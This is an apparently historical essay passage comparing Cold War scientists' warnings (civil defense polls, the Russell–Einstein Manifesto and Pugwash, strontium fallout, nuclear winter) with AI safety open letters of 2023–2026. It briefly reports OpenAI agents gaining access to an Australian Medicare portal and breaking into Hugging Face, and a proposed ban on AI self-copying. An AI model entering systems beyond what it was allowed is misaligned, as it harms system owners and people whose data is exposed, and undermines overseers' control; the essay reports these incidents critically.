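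Survey respondents recognized the limits of civil defense. On average, they expected 27% of the population to survive an attack under existing conditions, and a little over half with the best shelters and evacuation combined. Although 57% thought there would be no time to evacuate, 77% wanted a national evacuation plan. These views can be consistent, since people may want a precaution even if they expect it to fail.

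The Federal Emergency Management Agency, which ran civil defense, paid for the survey, and Nehnevajsa attributed the opposition to "a small but vocal group". But the support may have been shallow, since half of it depended on the wording of the question. The government was spending 56 cents a person on civil defense at the time. When asked about "protecting people from nuclear war", 67.5% wanted to spend more, but only 33.9% did when asked about preparedness programs. Nehnevajsa also did not test whether survival advice makes people more afraid, which is a separate question from whether they think it provokes wars. A simple experiment could have compared people who read *Protect and Survive* with people who read a leaflet about floods, but nobody seems to have run one during the Cold War.

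### The Medicare disclosure

Humphrey wanted to hold back bad news until the government had a remedy. A similar choice arises in AI, where a company may know about an incident before any government does. In June 2026, one of OpenAI's agents gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government in September. The company later called its response "not good enough".

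Waiting was easier to defend in 1953, because an American who heard how many bombs the Soviet Union had could do very little about it that week. Humphrey could reasonably ask what the announcement was for. The people who run a health portal, however, can check their records, close the gap and find out whether anyone's data is at risk, and these tasks get harder as the weeks pass. OpenAI might fairly have wanted to establish what had happened before alarming the public, but that did not justify keeping the portal's owner waiting, because a private call to Canberra in August would have frightened only the officials who needed to know.

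## Scientists' manifestos from Russell–Einstein to the AI statements

Scientists who know of a danger can tell the public or speak privately to people in power. In July 1955 the philosopher Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and nine others told the public that a war with hydrogen bombs might end the human race. Through the Pugwash conferences, which grew out of their manifesto, scientists spoke privately to people in power. AI researchers have issued several public statements since 2023, some with tens of thousands of signers, but none has yet led to anything like Pugwash.

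### Who signed and who refused

Russell began alone, with a BBC radio talk called "Man's Peril" in December 1954. According to McMaster University's *Remember your humanity, and forget the rest*, he first suggested that neutral countries appoint a commission to study the effects of nuclear war. Frédéric Joliot-Curie, a French Nobel laureate and well-known Communist, then sent him a fan letter. Time reported that the letter gave Russell the idea of a joint warning by leading scientists of East and West.

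Russell cared more about the signatories' political mix than about how many were Nobel laureates. Either government could dismiss a warning from the other side's scientists as propaganda, and the American campaigners of 1946 had found no way to make their case in Moscow. Russell's own record helped, because he had staunchly defended Western policy in the late 1940s and was unlikely to be taken for a Soviet sympathizer.

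Einstein asked Russell to write the manifesto. On April 18, 1955, Russell was flying from Rome to Paris when the pilot announced Einstein's death. Russell thought the plan was over, but a letter from Einstein was waiting at his hotel. McMaster University's *Einstein's Approval of the Manifesto* quotes it: "I am gladly willing to sign your excellent statement."

Russell recalled in *The Autobiography of Bertrand Russell* that others were harder to persuade. Niels Bohr, whom Einstein had expected to agree, ignored letters and telegrams for weeks and then replied that he wanted nothing to do with the plan. Members of the Soviet Academy of Sciences praised it warmly but wouldn't sign. Otto Hahn, the German chemist who had discovered nuclear fission, was working on his own statement. Lord Adrian, the president of the Royal Society, agreed with the principles but found the text too eloquent. Russell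 never heard back from a Chinese scientist and thought he had probably written to the wrong address.

Joliot-Curie nearly dropped out as well. Russell had written that death would be sudden only for "a fortunate minority", and cut "fortunate" when Joliot-Curie objected that there is nothing fortunate about dying. Joliot-Curie later wanted further changes, but Einstein had died and could not approve them. Joliot-Curie's deputy reached London at 11:30 on the night before the launch, and after midnight Russell persuaded him to accept footnotes instead. One footnote qualified the call to renounce war with the words "as a means of settling differences between States", which presumably meant that the call did not cover revolutions.

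The final list of signers was less balanced than Russell had hoped, and Leopold Infeld of Poland was the only one from a Communist country. Even so, *Russell, Einstein and the Philosophy of Non-Absolute Pacifism* (Blitz, 2000) describes the manifesto as the first declaration against nuclear war signed by both Communist and non-Communist scientists.

Hahn's rival statement, the Mainau Declaration, came out the same month. Eventually 52 Nobel laureates signed it, but the organizers had invited no Communists and did not have Einstein, and Blitz judges that it had less impact than the Russell–Einstein Manifesto. Having more laureates evidently didn't make up for these absences, though we can't tell from one pair of statements whether the lack of Communists or the lack of Einstein was responsible.

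### What the manifesto asked for

The Russell–Einstein Manifesto reported that experts thought a nuclear war could kill everyone, because fallout from many hydrogen bombs might spread across the world. It did not claim that this was certain, but it added that "the men who know most are the most gloomy."

The *Russell-Einstein Manifesto* (1955) asked scientists to hold a conference on the danger and governments to acknowledge publicly that a world war could not serve their purposes. In a covering letter to heads of state (*A statement on nuclear weapons*), Russell also asked each of them to state an opinion in public.

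The Russell–Einstein Manifesto does not call for an end to nuclear tests, although Kraft and Sachse (2020) write in *The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs* that its signers called for one. Russell and Einstein would have welcomed a ban on nuclear weapons as a first step, but they expected both sides to start making hydrogen bombs again as soon as a war broke out. Their remedy was to abolish war, which they admitted would require "distasteful limitations of national sovereignty".

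Russell had booked a small room in London's Caxton Hall because he doubted that many reporters would come, but by the day of the launch he needed its largest hall. The physicist Joseph Rotblat, the only signer who had worked on the Manhattan Project, chaired the event. Rotblat (1998) recalled in *Bertrand Russell and the Pugwash Movement* that newspapers all over the world covered the manifesto and that hundreds of supportive letters and cables followed. McMaster University also reports hostile responses, some from scientists who had refused to sign.

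Nine days after the Russell–Einstein manifesto was released, the leaders of the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France met in Geneva, but they had arranged that meeting in the spring. Leaders came closest to the acknowledgment Russell wanted in 1985, when Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev jointly declared that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". That declaration came thirty years after the manifesto, so it is hard to call it a reply.

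### A conference in Nova Scotia

Scientists could hold a conference without waiting for any government. Within days of the Russell–Einstein Manifesto's launch, Cyrus Eaton, a Canadian-born industrialist, offered to pay for one at his house in Pugwash, a village in Nova Scotia. Some of the organizers suspected a hoax, since British children knew Captain Pugwash as a cartoon pirate. The organizers also already planned to meet in India, but the Suez crisis and the Hungarian uprising ended that plan in 1956, so they went back to Eaton. Twenty-two scientists met at Pugwash in July 1957, including seven from the United States, three from the Soviet Union and one from China.

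Rotblat thought the meeting would probably break up in disagreement. At the first session, the Soviet group's interpreter embellished a colleague's statement with party propaganda. Eugene Rabinowitch, a native Russian speaker, told him this wasn't quite what the man had said and gave the correct translation. The participants then managed to agree on a report about radiation hazards, a subject that had divided scientists within the West.

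In December the organizers disagreed about what kind of meetings to hold next. Russell wanted large meetings that would address resolutions to the world. Leo Szilard, the physicist who had campaigned with Einstein in 1946, wanted small ones on immediate political problems, aimed at governments. The organizers chose small meetings and did not invite reporters. Rotblat (2001) explained in *The Early Days of Pugwash* that participants represented only themselves, which let them speak more freely than official delegates usually could. A Soviet physicist could explore a compromise on inspections without committing the Soviet government to it.

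Discretion led to conflict with Eaton, who wanted more publicity and began campaigning on his own. In 1959 the American organizers publicly distanced themselves from him. They also wanted to replace the name Pugwash with COSWA, for Conferences on Science and World Affairs. When others objected, they offered P-COSWA, with a silent P.

Each side also tried to use the conferences. The Soviet delegation's leader, Alexander Topchiev, formally invited Pugwash to a disarmament congress in Moscow, but privately thanked Rotblat for persuading the committee to decline. A British Foreign Office official complained that Rotblat ignored the government's advice on whom to invite.

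### From private talks to treaties

The best-documented example of Pugwash's influence is the 1963 treaty that ended most nuclear testing above ground. Rotblat quotes Lord Zuckerman, who was the British government's chief scientific adviser during the negotiations, as saying that pressure from Pugwash "played a real part in pushing us along". Zuckerman had seen the process from inside, but he was speaking at a public meeting nearly thirty years later, and Rotblat had been Pugwash's first secretary-general.

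At a Pugwash conference in London in September 1962, American and Soviet scientists proposed sealed automatic stations, known as black boxes, to detect underground nuclear explosions. The stations might reduce the need for foreign inspectors, whom the Soviet government regarded as spies. That December, Nikita Khrushchev brought the idea into the test-ban negotiations by offering President Kennedy three such stations on Soviet soil. The two governments still could not agree on how many inspections they needed, and their treaty left out underground tests, so it didn't use the stations.

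Historians have made a similar case about the 1972 treaty limiting missile defenses. American scientists at a 1964 conference in India argued that such defenses would only drive the other side to build more missiles. Soviet officials at first found it odd to object to a purely defensive weapon, but they eventually signed the treaty. Kraft and Sachse report that the political scientist Bernd Kubbig called the Pugwash scientists "icebreakers." The word seems fair because American officials later made the same argument directly to the Soviet government, and both countries had reason to avoid the expense.

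The evidence doesn't support McMaster University's claim that Pugwash played "a crucial role" in the 1963 treaty. Kraft and Sachse are more cautious about its influence on governments, and they don't accept the scientists' claim that they could set politics aside. National posturing was constant at the meetings, but the participants did have repeated contact with one another. By 1967, some 430 scientists had attended at least one conference, and some of them went on to advise governments.

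### The AI statements

The table compares the main AI statements with the manifesto. Its last column lists what happened after each statement, though the statement did not necessarily cause it.

| Statement | Length | Signers | Addressee | Request | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russell–Einstein Manifesto, July 1955 | About 1,100 words | 11, nearly all scientists | Governments, scientists and the public | A scientists' conference; public acknowledgment that world war serves no one | Pugwash conferences from 1957 |
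| Pause letter, March 2023 | About 600 words | Over 30,000 eventually | AI laboratories, then governments | A six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | No major laboratory paused |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | 22 words | Hundreds of researchers and executives | Nobody in particular | Treat extinction from AI as a global priority | British-hosted AI safety summit, November 2023 |
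| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | About 30 words | Over 50,000 within weeks | Nobody in particular | A ban until scientists broadly agree it is safe and the public strongly supports it | No ban in the United States or China |
| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | Short letter | 1,324 AI company employees by August 2 | US government | Support for international work on ways to slow automated AI development | Endorsements from OpenAI and Anthropic; a US–China AI dialogue announced in September |

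The Future of Life Institute organized the pause letter and the superintelligence statement, which concerned AI that would outperform people at almost all mental work. More than 50,000 people signed the superintelligence statement, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*. The Center organized the extinction statement.

The pause letter was the easiest to judge because its signers had asked for a pause of at least six months. Six months later the laboratories were still training larger systems, and Elon Musk, one of the best-known signers, had announced his own AI company. Max Tegmark, head of the Future of Life Institute, thought the letter had still done more than he expected, and pointed to hearings in the US Senate and the coming British summit. But the release of ChatGPT the previous November had already got politicians' attention. Britain's prime minister met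 the heads of the leading AI companies to discuss the dangers a week before the extinction statement appeared, so that statement can't have started his interest either.

The extinction statement deliberately asked for very little. Dan Hendrycks, the Center for AI Safety's director, told the New York Times that a long list of proposals would have diluted the message. Because the statement was a single sentence, people who disagreed about regulation, open software and China could all sign it. But because it asked for so little, nobody could say afterward whether a government had complied.

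"Pacing the Frontier" was more specific, though less so than many readers thought. CNN's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) reported that the signers had urged the government to slow AI down. MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026) quotes them as requesting help with "the technical and governance tools needed" to do so. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes these as tools for a slowdown if it ever becomes necessary. Reading the statement as a call to slow down is the same mistake as reading a call for a test ban into the Russell–Einstein Manifesto. When a warning is frightening, people seem to assume that its signers must have demanded something drastic.

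### Insiders as signers

None of the signers of the 1955 Russell–Einstein Manifesto was building bombs. But according to the blogger Willison (2026), the July 2026 signers include OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Ilya Sutskever, who left OpenAI to found a competitor. People in these jobs know more about current systems than outsiders do. They could also slow the work themselves, so it seems odd at first that they wrote to Washington.

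*AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) compares AI companies to players who would all do better by cooperating, but who each do better individually by defecting. A company that slows down by itself loses customers and staff to its rivals, and the danger remains. A joint letter can't remove that incentive, but it lets employees at each company see how many employees at rival companies are worried too.

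Employees of Google and OpenAI signed an open letter asking for limits on military AI. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* quotes their complaint that the government was trying to divide the companies "with fear that the other will give in". They argued that this tactic works only while neither side knows where the other stands.

The July letter's effect is hard to isolate because it came out a week after OpenAI revealed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Axios reports that Sam Altman, who had been a leading proponent of faster development, said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause its own training. He then said on a podcast, "We may have to pace the rate of AI development". The AI blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, says the letter made him noticeably more hopeful, partly because so many people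 were willing to sign. The letter did reveal how widespread the worry was inside the companies, but the break-in gave Altman a more immediate reason to change his mind.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, followed in September with an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed three steps: placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of development across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed itself to the first step alone, and Altman promised that OpenAI would match it. The head of a company can open it to inspection, whereas Bertrand Russell had no control over the weapons he warned about. On September 29, President Trump and six technology companies signed an accord that included outside auditors, but it is voluntary and has no legal force.

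The same month, more than twenty researchers published a paper on a possible intelligence explosion, in which AI systems speed up AI research and so produce still better AI systems. They tentatively extrapolated that by mid-2028 AI could automate research projects that take months. Unlike an open letter, whose signatures readers can only confirm are real, a paper like this gives them a trend to check, and they can reject the conclusion if the trend breaks.

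### The missing Joliot-Curie

The companies Nolan names in connection with the July letter are all American or American-owned. They compete with each other, but Chinese officials could still read the letter as one country's position. It lacks the political mix that Russell spent months trying to get, and the international effort it calls for can't work without China.

The closest AI equivalent to Pugwash, the International Dialogues on AI Safety, developed separately from the major AI statements. It began in England in October 2023 and has since brought Chinese and Western scientists together several times. After a 2024 meeting in Beijing, the participants recalled that scientists had helped governments avoid a nuclear catastrophe during the Cold War, and proposed limits such as a ban on AI systems copying themselves without human approval. It is hard to know whether these talks have influenced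 Chinese or Western governments, though Pugwash had not contributed to a treaty at the same age either.

### Objections and replies

Critics accuse the executives who sign of self-interest. By warning that AI could overpower humanity, executives also tell investors that their product is powerful, and strict rules might burden small competitors more than large ones. Quartz made a version of this charge when it called an earlier essay of Amodei's, from January 2026, a "positioning statement". Amodei had himself described the trillions of dollars at stake as a "trap". Admitting a conflict of interest doesn't remove it, but the charge is more convincing against some signers than others. Geoffrey Hinton left Google so that he could speak freely, and signed the extinction statement weeks later. The signers of the superintelligence statement wanted to forbid what several AI companies say they are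 trying to build.

Ordinary employees of AI companies face pressure to stay quiet. In 2024 current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter asking for protection from retaliation. They said that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns, according to the South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*. If they were right, the number of signatures from inside the companies may understate the concern there.

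A long list of names can also suggest more agreement than exists. The first version of the pause letter carried false signatures, including those of China's president, Xi Jinping, and of Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who disagreed with it. Its organizers had to start verifying names. Even real signatures come only from people who agreed, and organizers don't publish the names of those who refused. We know a good deal about who turned Russell down because he wrote about it in his memoirs. Bohr was one of them, and he knew as much as anyone about nuclear physics, so his refusal makes the manifesto's claim that "the men who know most are the most gloomy" less convincing.

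The longest-lasting complaint is that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI already does. The 2024 Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article that preferred a comparison with nuclear winter made this complaint, arguing that disinformation, polarization and fake media were doing damage while commentators braced for "the machine overlords". The linguist Emily Bender, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and two co-authors had already criticized the pause letter for the same reason, although the letter cited their work. They wanted rules on what companies were already doing, such as using people's writing and art without permission. Hendrycks replied that societies can manage several risks at once.

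Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists in Zurich, tested the complaint that warnings about AI catastrophe distract people from present harms. They ran experiments on more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Those who read headlines about AI catastrophe became more worried about it, but no less worried about present harms such as bias and misinformation. This is good evidence that the warnings don't distract the public, but weaker evidence about legislators, who may have time for only one AI bill this year.

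## Fallout and nuclear winter as scientific warnings

Cold War scientists warned the public about both present harm and future catastrophe. In the 1950s they told parents that nuclear tests were putting radioactive strontium into children's bones, and in 1983 they told the public that smoke from a nuclear war could freeze the continents. The fallout campaign preceded the 1963 test ban. The 1983 campaign made nuclear winter famous, but it is much harder to connect to any change in opinion or policy. Hoes and Gilardi didn't test which kind of warning people are more likely to act on.

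### From the explosion to the bone

Splitting uranium or plutonium atoms produces some strontium-90, a radioactive form of the metal strontium. A hydrogen bomb throws it so high that it can drift around the world for a year or more before rain and snow bring it down. It settles on pasture, and cows eat it with the grass. Because strontium behaves chemically like calcium, some of it passes into the cows' milk. Children who drink the milk absorb the strontium into their growing bones and teeth. Strontium-90 takes about 29 years to lose half its radioactivity, so it can irradiate the bone marrow for decades and may cause leukemia or bone cancer.

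Most people first heard of fallout because of the Lucky Dragon, a Japanese tuna boat. On March 1, 1954, the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb, code-named Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. It was about two and a half times as powerful as its designers had expected. White ash fell for hours on the boat, which *From Activism to Apathy* (Boyer, 1984) places 85 miles from the test site. All 23 crew members fell ill, and the radio operator, Aikichi Kuboyama, died that September. By the following summer, some 30 million Japanese had signed petitions against hydrogen bombs.

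Lewis Strauss of the Atomic Energy Commission told reporters that the boat must have been inside the danger zone the United States had announced, but it was outside. He also suggested that the men's skin injuries came from a chemical in the burnt coral rather than from radioactivity. The Commission waited until February 1955 to disclose that Bravo had contaminated about 7,000 square miles.

Officials and their critics could use the same data and reach opposite conclusions. Edward Teller, the physicist who had done most to promote the hydrogen bomb, wrote in 1958 that worldwide fallout was about as dangerous as being an ounce overweight. Linus Pauling, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist, warned of many thousands of cancers and damaged babies. They disagreed about whether very small doses do any harm, which nobody could settle at the time. The two sides also described risk differently. The government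 usually talked about the risk to each person, and its critics about the total harm. A one-in-a-million risk of death is too small for one person to worry about, but it would mean 3,000 deaths among the three billion people then alive.

In January 1958 Pauling gave the United Nations a petition against testing from more than 9,000 scientists in over 40 countries. A Senate subcommittee later demanded the names of those who had helped him collect signatures, and he refused. The physician Albert Schweitzer had made a similar appeal by radio in April 1957. According to *Blacklisting Schweitzer*, the appeal helped a protest campaign in Sweden and inspired the physicist Andrei Sakharov to press the Soviet government in private, but no American station broadcast it.

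### The St. Louis tooth survey

Scientists and physicians in St. Louis found a way for families to take part in fallout research. Baby teeth preserve the strontium a child took in while the teeth were forming, and children shed them naturally. In December 1958 the Committee for Nuclear Information, a local group of scientists and citizens, decided to collect them. Louise Reiss, a physician, ran the collection with many women volunteers, who held what Missouri Encyclopedia calls "Tooth Roundups" in schools. Each child who sent a tooth got a pin that read "I Gave My Tooth to Science."

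The Public Health Service paid for a laboratory at Washington University, where steel plates from a First World War battleship shielded the radiation counter. By the time the laboratory began work in 1961, the volunteers had already cataloged tens of thousands of teeth. Becker Medical Library reports that they had collected almost 300,000 by the end of the survey in 1970, and that the strontium in the teeth had risen and fallen with the bomb tests.

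Many accounts report that children born in 1963 had 50 times as much strontium-90 in their teeth as those born in 1950. That result can't have contributed to the test ban treaty of 1963, because children start to lose their baby teeth at about six, and nobody could have had a supply of teeth from children born that year until the end of the decade. Yet UNC Gillings School of Global Public Health's *Cold War cache of 100,000 baby teeth provides unique opportunity* says that the researchers shared these findings with President Kennedy and the Senate, leading to the treaty. The results that Reiss published in *Science* in November 1961 covered children born in the early 1950s and showed a much smaller increase.

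The teeth also measured exposure rather than harm. Parents could learn that strontium was reaching children in St. Louis, but nobody could tell from a tooth whether a child would get leukemia. Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *St. Louis Baby Tooth* describes an ongoing study of how exposure affected the donors' later health.

### Dr. Spock and the mothers

The National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy, or SANE, began in 1957 as a meeting of 27 prominent citizens worried about fallout. Norman Cousins, who had brought the Hiroshima Maidens to New York, co-chaired it. That November, SANE bought a full-page ad in the New York Times to warn that "we are facing a danger unlike any danger that has ever existed". The Harvard Crimson's *Professors Request End of Arms Race* (1957) reports that the ad's 48 signers wanted an immediate end to nuclear explosions and UN control of outer space.

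SANE's later advertisements were narrower. One from the spring of 1958, which Time's *How Sane the SANE?* described with some irritation, warned that tests would harm thousands of babies. It told readers to write to the president and their congressmen or organize a local group. By that summer, SANE had about 130 chapters and some 25,000 members, according to *National Committee For a Sane Nuclear Policy*. It lost many of them after 1960, when Senator Thomas Dodd accused it of harboring communists and Cousins handled the charge badly.

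SANE's best-known advertisement appeared in April 1962, after both superpowers had abandoned a three-year pause in nuclear testing. It showed Benjamin Spock, whose book on baby care was in millions of American homes, frowning down at a little girl, with the caption "Dr. Spock is worried." Time quoted him as writing that past tests troubled him less than "the prospect of endless future ones." Mothers already trusted his advice on fevers and colic, though he was not a physicist. A hostile reader wrote in Time's *Letters* (1962) that SANE's message amounted to "Liberty is expendable. Don't let me die."

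On November 1, 1961, women in some 60 cities left their kitchens and jobs for a day to demonstrate against nuclear testing. The organizers, Women Strike for Peace, claimed 50,000 participants, which may be too high. Members pushed strollers on picket lines and protested about contaminated milk. When the House Un-American Activities Committee summoned some of them in December 1962 to ask about communists, others filled the hearing room, bringing babies and giving the witnesses flowers, and newspapers mostly mocked the committee.

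### Why the treaty came in 1963

The Limited Test Ban Treaty, which the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed on August 5, 1963, banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Some accounts give the protesters nearly all the credit. The Appendix's *Atomic Anxiety and the Tooth Fairy* (2014) says the tooth survey "ultimately persuaded" Kennedy to sign, and The Week's *Louise Reiss, 1920–2011* says Kennedy telephoned Reiss at home in 1961.

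There is better evidence than a telephone call that fallout warnings influenced Kennedy. When he presented the treaty to Americans in July 1963, he spoke of "children and grandchildren with cancer in their bones" (quoted in CounterPunch's *Nuclear Fallout and Baby Teeth*, 2022). He admitted that their number might seem statistically small but said this was not a statistical issue, which put him on Pauling's side of the argument about counting. Reiss's husband Eric, also a physician, presented the tooth results to the Senate. Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, later gave Women Strike for Peace, SANE and Pauling the main credit for moving Kennedy toward a ban.

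But fallout was only one of four reasons Kennedy gave for the treaty. He also said it would ease tension, slow the spread of nuclear weapons and limit the arms race. American officials particularly wanted to make it harder for China to get the bomb. Boyer reports that in late 1959, 77% of Americans favored continuing the pause in testing, but that public opposition to tests weakened whenever relations with Moscow got worse.

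The treaty's terms don't settle the question. The treaty banned the tests that spread strontium and allowed underground tests, which mostly didn't, as a government worried about parents' anger would want. Allowing underground tests also avoided the dispute over inspections, because each government could detect the other's atmospheric tests from a distance but not all of its underground ones.

In 1959 Eisenhower offered Khrushchev a ban limited to atmospheric tests. Kennedy and the British prime minister offered one in 1961 and again in August 1962, two months before the Cuban missile crisis. Khrushchev refused each time, then accepted in July 1963. The crisis therefore cannot explain why the Americans wanted such a treaty, but alarm about fallout probably can. The crisis better explains why Khrushchev changed his mind, along with his worsening quarrel with China. The National Academies' *Potential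 Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a report that Congress requested, says that concern about fallout led the three governments to negotiate the treaty, which describes the American and British governments better than the Soviet one.

The protesters also did more ordinary political work. Cousins carried messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev in the months before the agreement, then helped run a campaign to ratify the treaty when letters to Congress were heavily against it. The Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19.

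### Testing moves underground

The United States and the Soviet Union each conducted more nuclear tests after the treaty than before it, though almost all of the later tests were underground. Yet the protest movement dwindled. Boyer reports that 64% of Americans named war, especially nuclear war, as the country's most urgent problem in 1959, but only 16% did by 1965. The Student Peace Union's national conventions had once drawn hundreds of delegates, but only 25 came in the spring of 1964, and the group disbanded.

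SANE had told parents that testing was dangerous because it put strontium in milk. Once strontium levels began to fall, parents had little reason to protest against underground tests in Nevada. EBSCO's history of SANE says the treaty calmed fears of fallout and sped up the group's loss of members, and that SANE was then divided by its turn to the Vietnam War. Eugene Rabinowitch also blamed the decline on the end of the confrontation over Cuba and warmer relations with Moscow. Neither had anything to do with fallout, so the movement would probably have shrunk somewhat even if its advertisements had been about war from the beginning.

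### Smoke above the rain

Nuclear winter depends on smoke from cities set on fire by bombs. Burning buildings, fuel and plastics give off black soot, and if the fires are intense enough, they carry it high into the atmosphere. Sunlight heats the soot, which makes it rise further into the stratosphere, above the weather that would normally wash it out. There it can stay for years and spread around the world, absorbing sunlight that would have warmed the ground, so that crops fail even in countries that no bomb has hit.

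Scientists came to the idea of nuclear winter by studying other planets and other disasters. In 1971 the Mariner 9 spacecraft reached Mars during a global dust storm, and the astronomer Carl Sagan noticed that the dusty air was warm while the surface was unusually cold. He and his colleagues later used similar models to study volcanoes and the asteroid that may have killed the dinosaurs. In 1982 Paul Crutzen and John Birks pointed out that a nuclear war would also produce enormous amounts of smoke, enough to cut sunlight at noon by at least half and possibly by more than 99%.

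Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Sagan, known as TTAPS after their initials, put the smoke into their model. Their main case was a 5,000-megaton war with more than 10,000 explosions and over 200 million tonnes of smoke. *Nuclear winter*, published in *Science* on December 23, 1983, found that such wars could reduce sunlight to a few percent of normal and lower land temperatures to between −15 and −25°C. Even a 100-megaton attack could have severe effects if it was aimed at cities.

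The scientists who built the model knew it was crude. It treated the atmosphere as a single column of air, so no wind could carry warmth from the oceans to the land. It also used annual average sunlight, although a war in July would do far more damage to northern crops than one in January.

### Parade before Science

On October 30, 1983, nearly eight weeks before the Science paper came out, Sagan described nuclear winter in Parade, a magazine that came with Americans' Sunday newspapers. *Nuclear Autumn, Nuclear Winter* (Powell 2023), a master's thesis on the episode, recounts that Sagan hired the public relations firm Porter Novelli to promote a conference held in Washington the day after the article appeared. The conference drew about 500 participants and 100 journalists and included a satellite discussion with scientists in Moscow. *Nuclear Winter* (1985), a critical article in Reason,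 reports the firm's view that the American invasion of Grenada had helped the publicity, because reporters who came back from the island "quickly ran out of news" under restrictions on covering the invasion and needed another story.

Sagan could defend announcing the results two months before the paper was published. Other scientists had reviewed the work at a private meeting in April, and if the danger was real, an earlier warning mattered more than academic convention. His critics thought he was using an untested result to campaign against Reagan's arms policy, and some later alleged that the KGB had encouraged the theory. The early announcement probably did less damage than his confidence, since the gap was so short. He wrote in Foreign Affairs that winter that "there appears to be no significant disagreement in the conclusions", when most of the scientists who might disagree had hardly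 had time to run their own models.

Sagan (1983) also asked for a great deal, saying in the same article that safety from a climatic catastrophe required cutting the world's strategic arsenals to "a small percentage" of their size. A box headed "Something you can do" invited Parade's readers to write to Reagan and to the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov. At the conference, an Indonesian member of parliament told Sagan that all his country could do was pray and prepare for the worst. Sagan answered that "you can do a lot more than just pray", but Powell notes that he didn't suggest what.

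### Nuclear autumn and the Kuwaiti oil fires

In 1986 the climate scientists Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider reported in Foreign Affairs that three-dimensional models, which included winds and oceans, gave milder results. They thought "nuclear fall" was a better name, and "nuclear autumn" stuck. Harvests might still fail over much of the world, but human extinction now looked very unlikely. *Climate and Smoke*, the TTAPS group's 1990 paper, accepted part of the correction. It recalled that the group's first estimates had continental interiors cooling by 30 to 35°C. It now estimated that a full-scale war in summer would cool the northern middle latitudes by an average of 10 to 20°C, though some places could still cool by 35°C. For comparison, the last ice age was on average about 6°C colder than today.

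Sagan's forecast for Kuwait in 1991 did more harm to his reputation. Before the Gulf War, he and Turco warned that if Iraq set fire to Kuwait's oil wells, the smoke might rise high enough to damage harvests in South Asia. Retreating Iraqi troops lit more than 600 wells. The sky went dark at noon and the Gulf region cooled by several degrees, but most of the smoke stayed within a few miles of the ground and washed out within days or weeks. Sagan later listed the forecast among his mistakes. The failed forecast doesn't refute nuclear winter, because burning oil wells differ from a burning city. But it showed that even a very large quantity of black smoke can stay low, and the theory depends on smoke rising high into the atmosphere.

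### Estimates since 2007

Scientists still disagree about how much soot a nuclear war would send into the stratosphere. Ross (2025) recounts in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* that university researchers began studying nuclear winter again in 2007 with better models. They found that even a war between India and Pakistan could cool the world enough to reduce harvests, and that one between the United States and Russia could cool it at least as much as the last ice age did. In 2022 a team led by Lili Xia estimated that more than five billion people could starve after a war between the United States and Russia. Scientists at the American weapons laboratories reply that much less soot would reach the stratosphere.

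The National Academies' 2025 report did not choose between them. Its committee ran no models and left out radioactive fallout. It proposed that future studies use four scenarios, with 2,000, 400, 150 and one warhead, because many older studies had assumed tens of thousands of powerful weapons that no longer exist. According to the report, uncertainty accumulates at every step from the choice of targets to the price of grain, and is especially large for what burns in a modern city and how people would respond. Ross writes that there is still agreement that the world will cool substantially if a great deal of soot gets high enough.

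Ross also argues that institutional interests have shaped the dispute, because the laboratories design nuclear weapons and nuclear winter undermines the case for striking first. He concedes that the university scientists weren't politically neutral either. Each side's funding is a reason to check its assumptions, but we can't infer from it how high the smoke would rise. A United Nations panel is due to report in 2027 on the effects of nuclear war.

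### What the polls recorded

Powell looked for the campaign's effect in opinion polls and found very little. He averaged the responses to survey questions about the likelihood of nuclear war and found that the share of people who thought it likely had already peaked at about 40% in 1982 and was about 39% in 1983. That one-point difference isn't meaningful by itself, because the questions were worded differently and covered periods ranging from "the next few years" to no time limit.

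Powell's better evidence is a question that pollsters for Time magazine repeated in the same words. The share of Americans who worried "a lot" about nuclear war rose from 51% in June 1983 to 59% in late September. It was 60% in December, after the Parade article, the conference and Sagan's appearance on ABC following *The Day After*. The worry therefore grew before Americans had heard of nuclear winter, and the obvious explanation is the Soviet attack on a Korean airliner on September 1. Powell suggests that people were already saturated.

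But Sagan had warned that a nuclear war would be worse than people supposed, not that one was becoming more likely. If anything, he thought the theory made a first strike less rational and so less likely. A question about the consequences of war would therefore be a fairer test. The share of Americans who said they would not want to survive an all-out nuclear war rose from 53% in March 1982 to 63% in November 1985. Nuclear winter may have contributed to that change, but so may the film, and the polls can't separate their effects.

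Sagan may have had more success with leaders. Mikhail Gorbachev said in 2000 that the models of nuclear winter had been a great stimulus to act. He was speaking years later, though, and he also had economic reasons to want fewer weapons.

### A child's tooth and a climate model

In 1961, a mother in St. Louis knew that the milk she served contained strontium, and scientists could measure it in her own child. The estimate of how many children would fall ill came from a calculation much like Sagan's, but she didn't need that estimate to be alarmed. Parade's readers had only a calculation about the effects of a nuclear war. Most of them already expected to die in such a war, and those who expected to die in its first hour had little personal reason to care about the winter that would follow.

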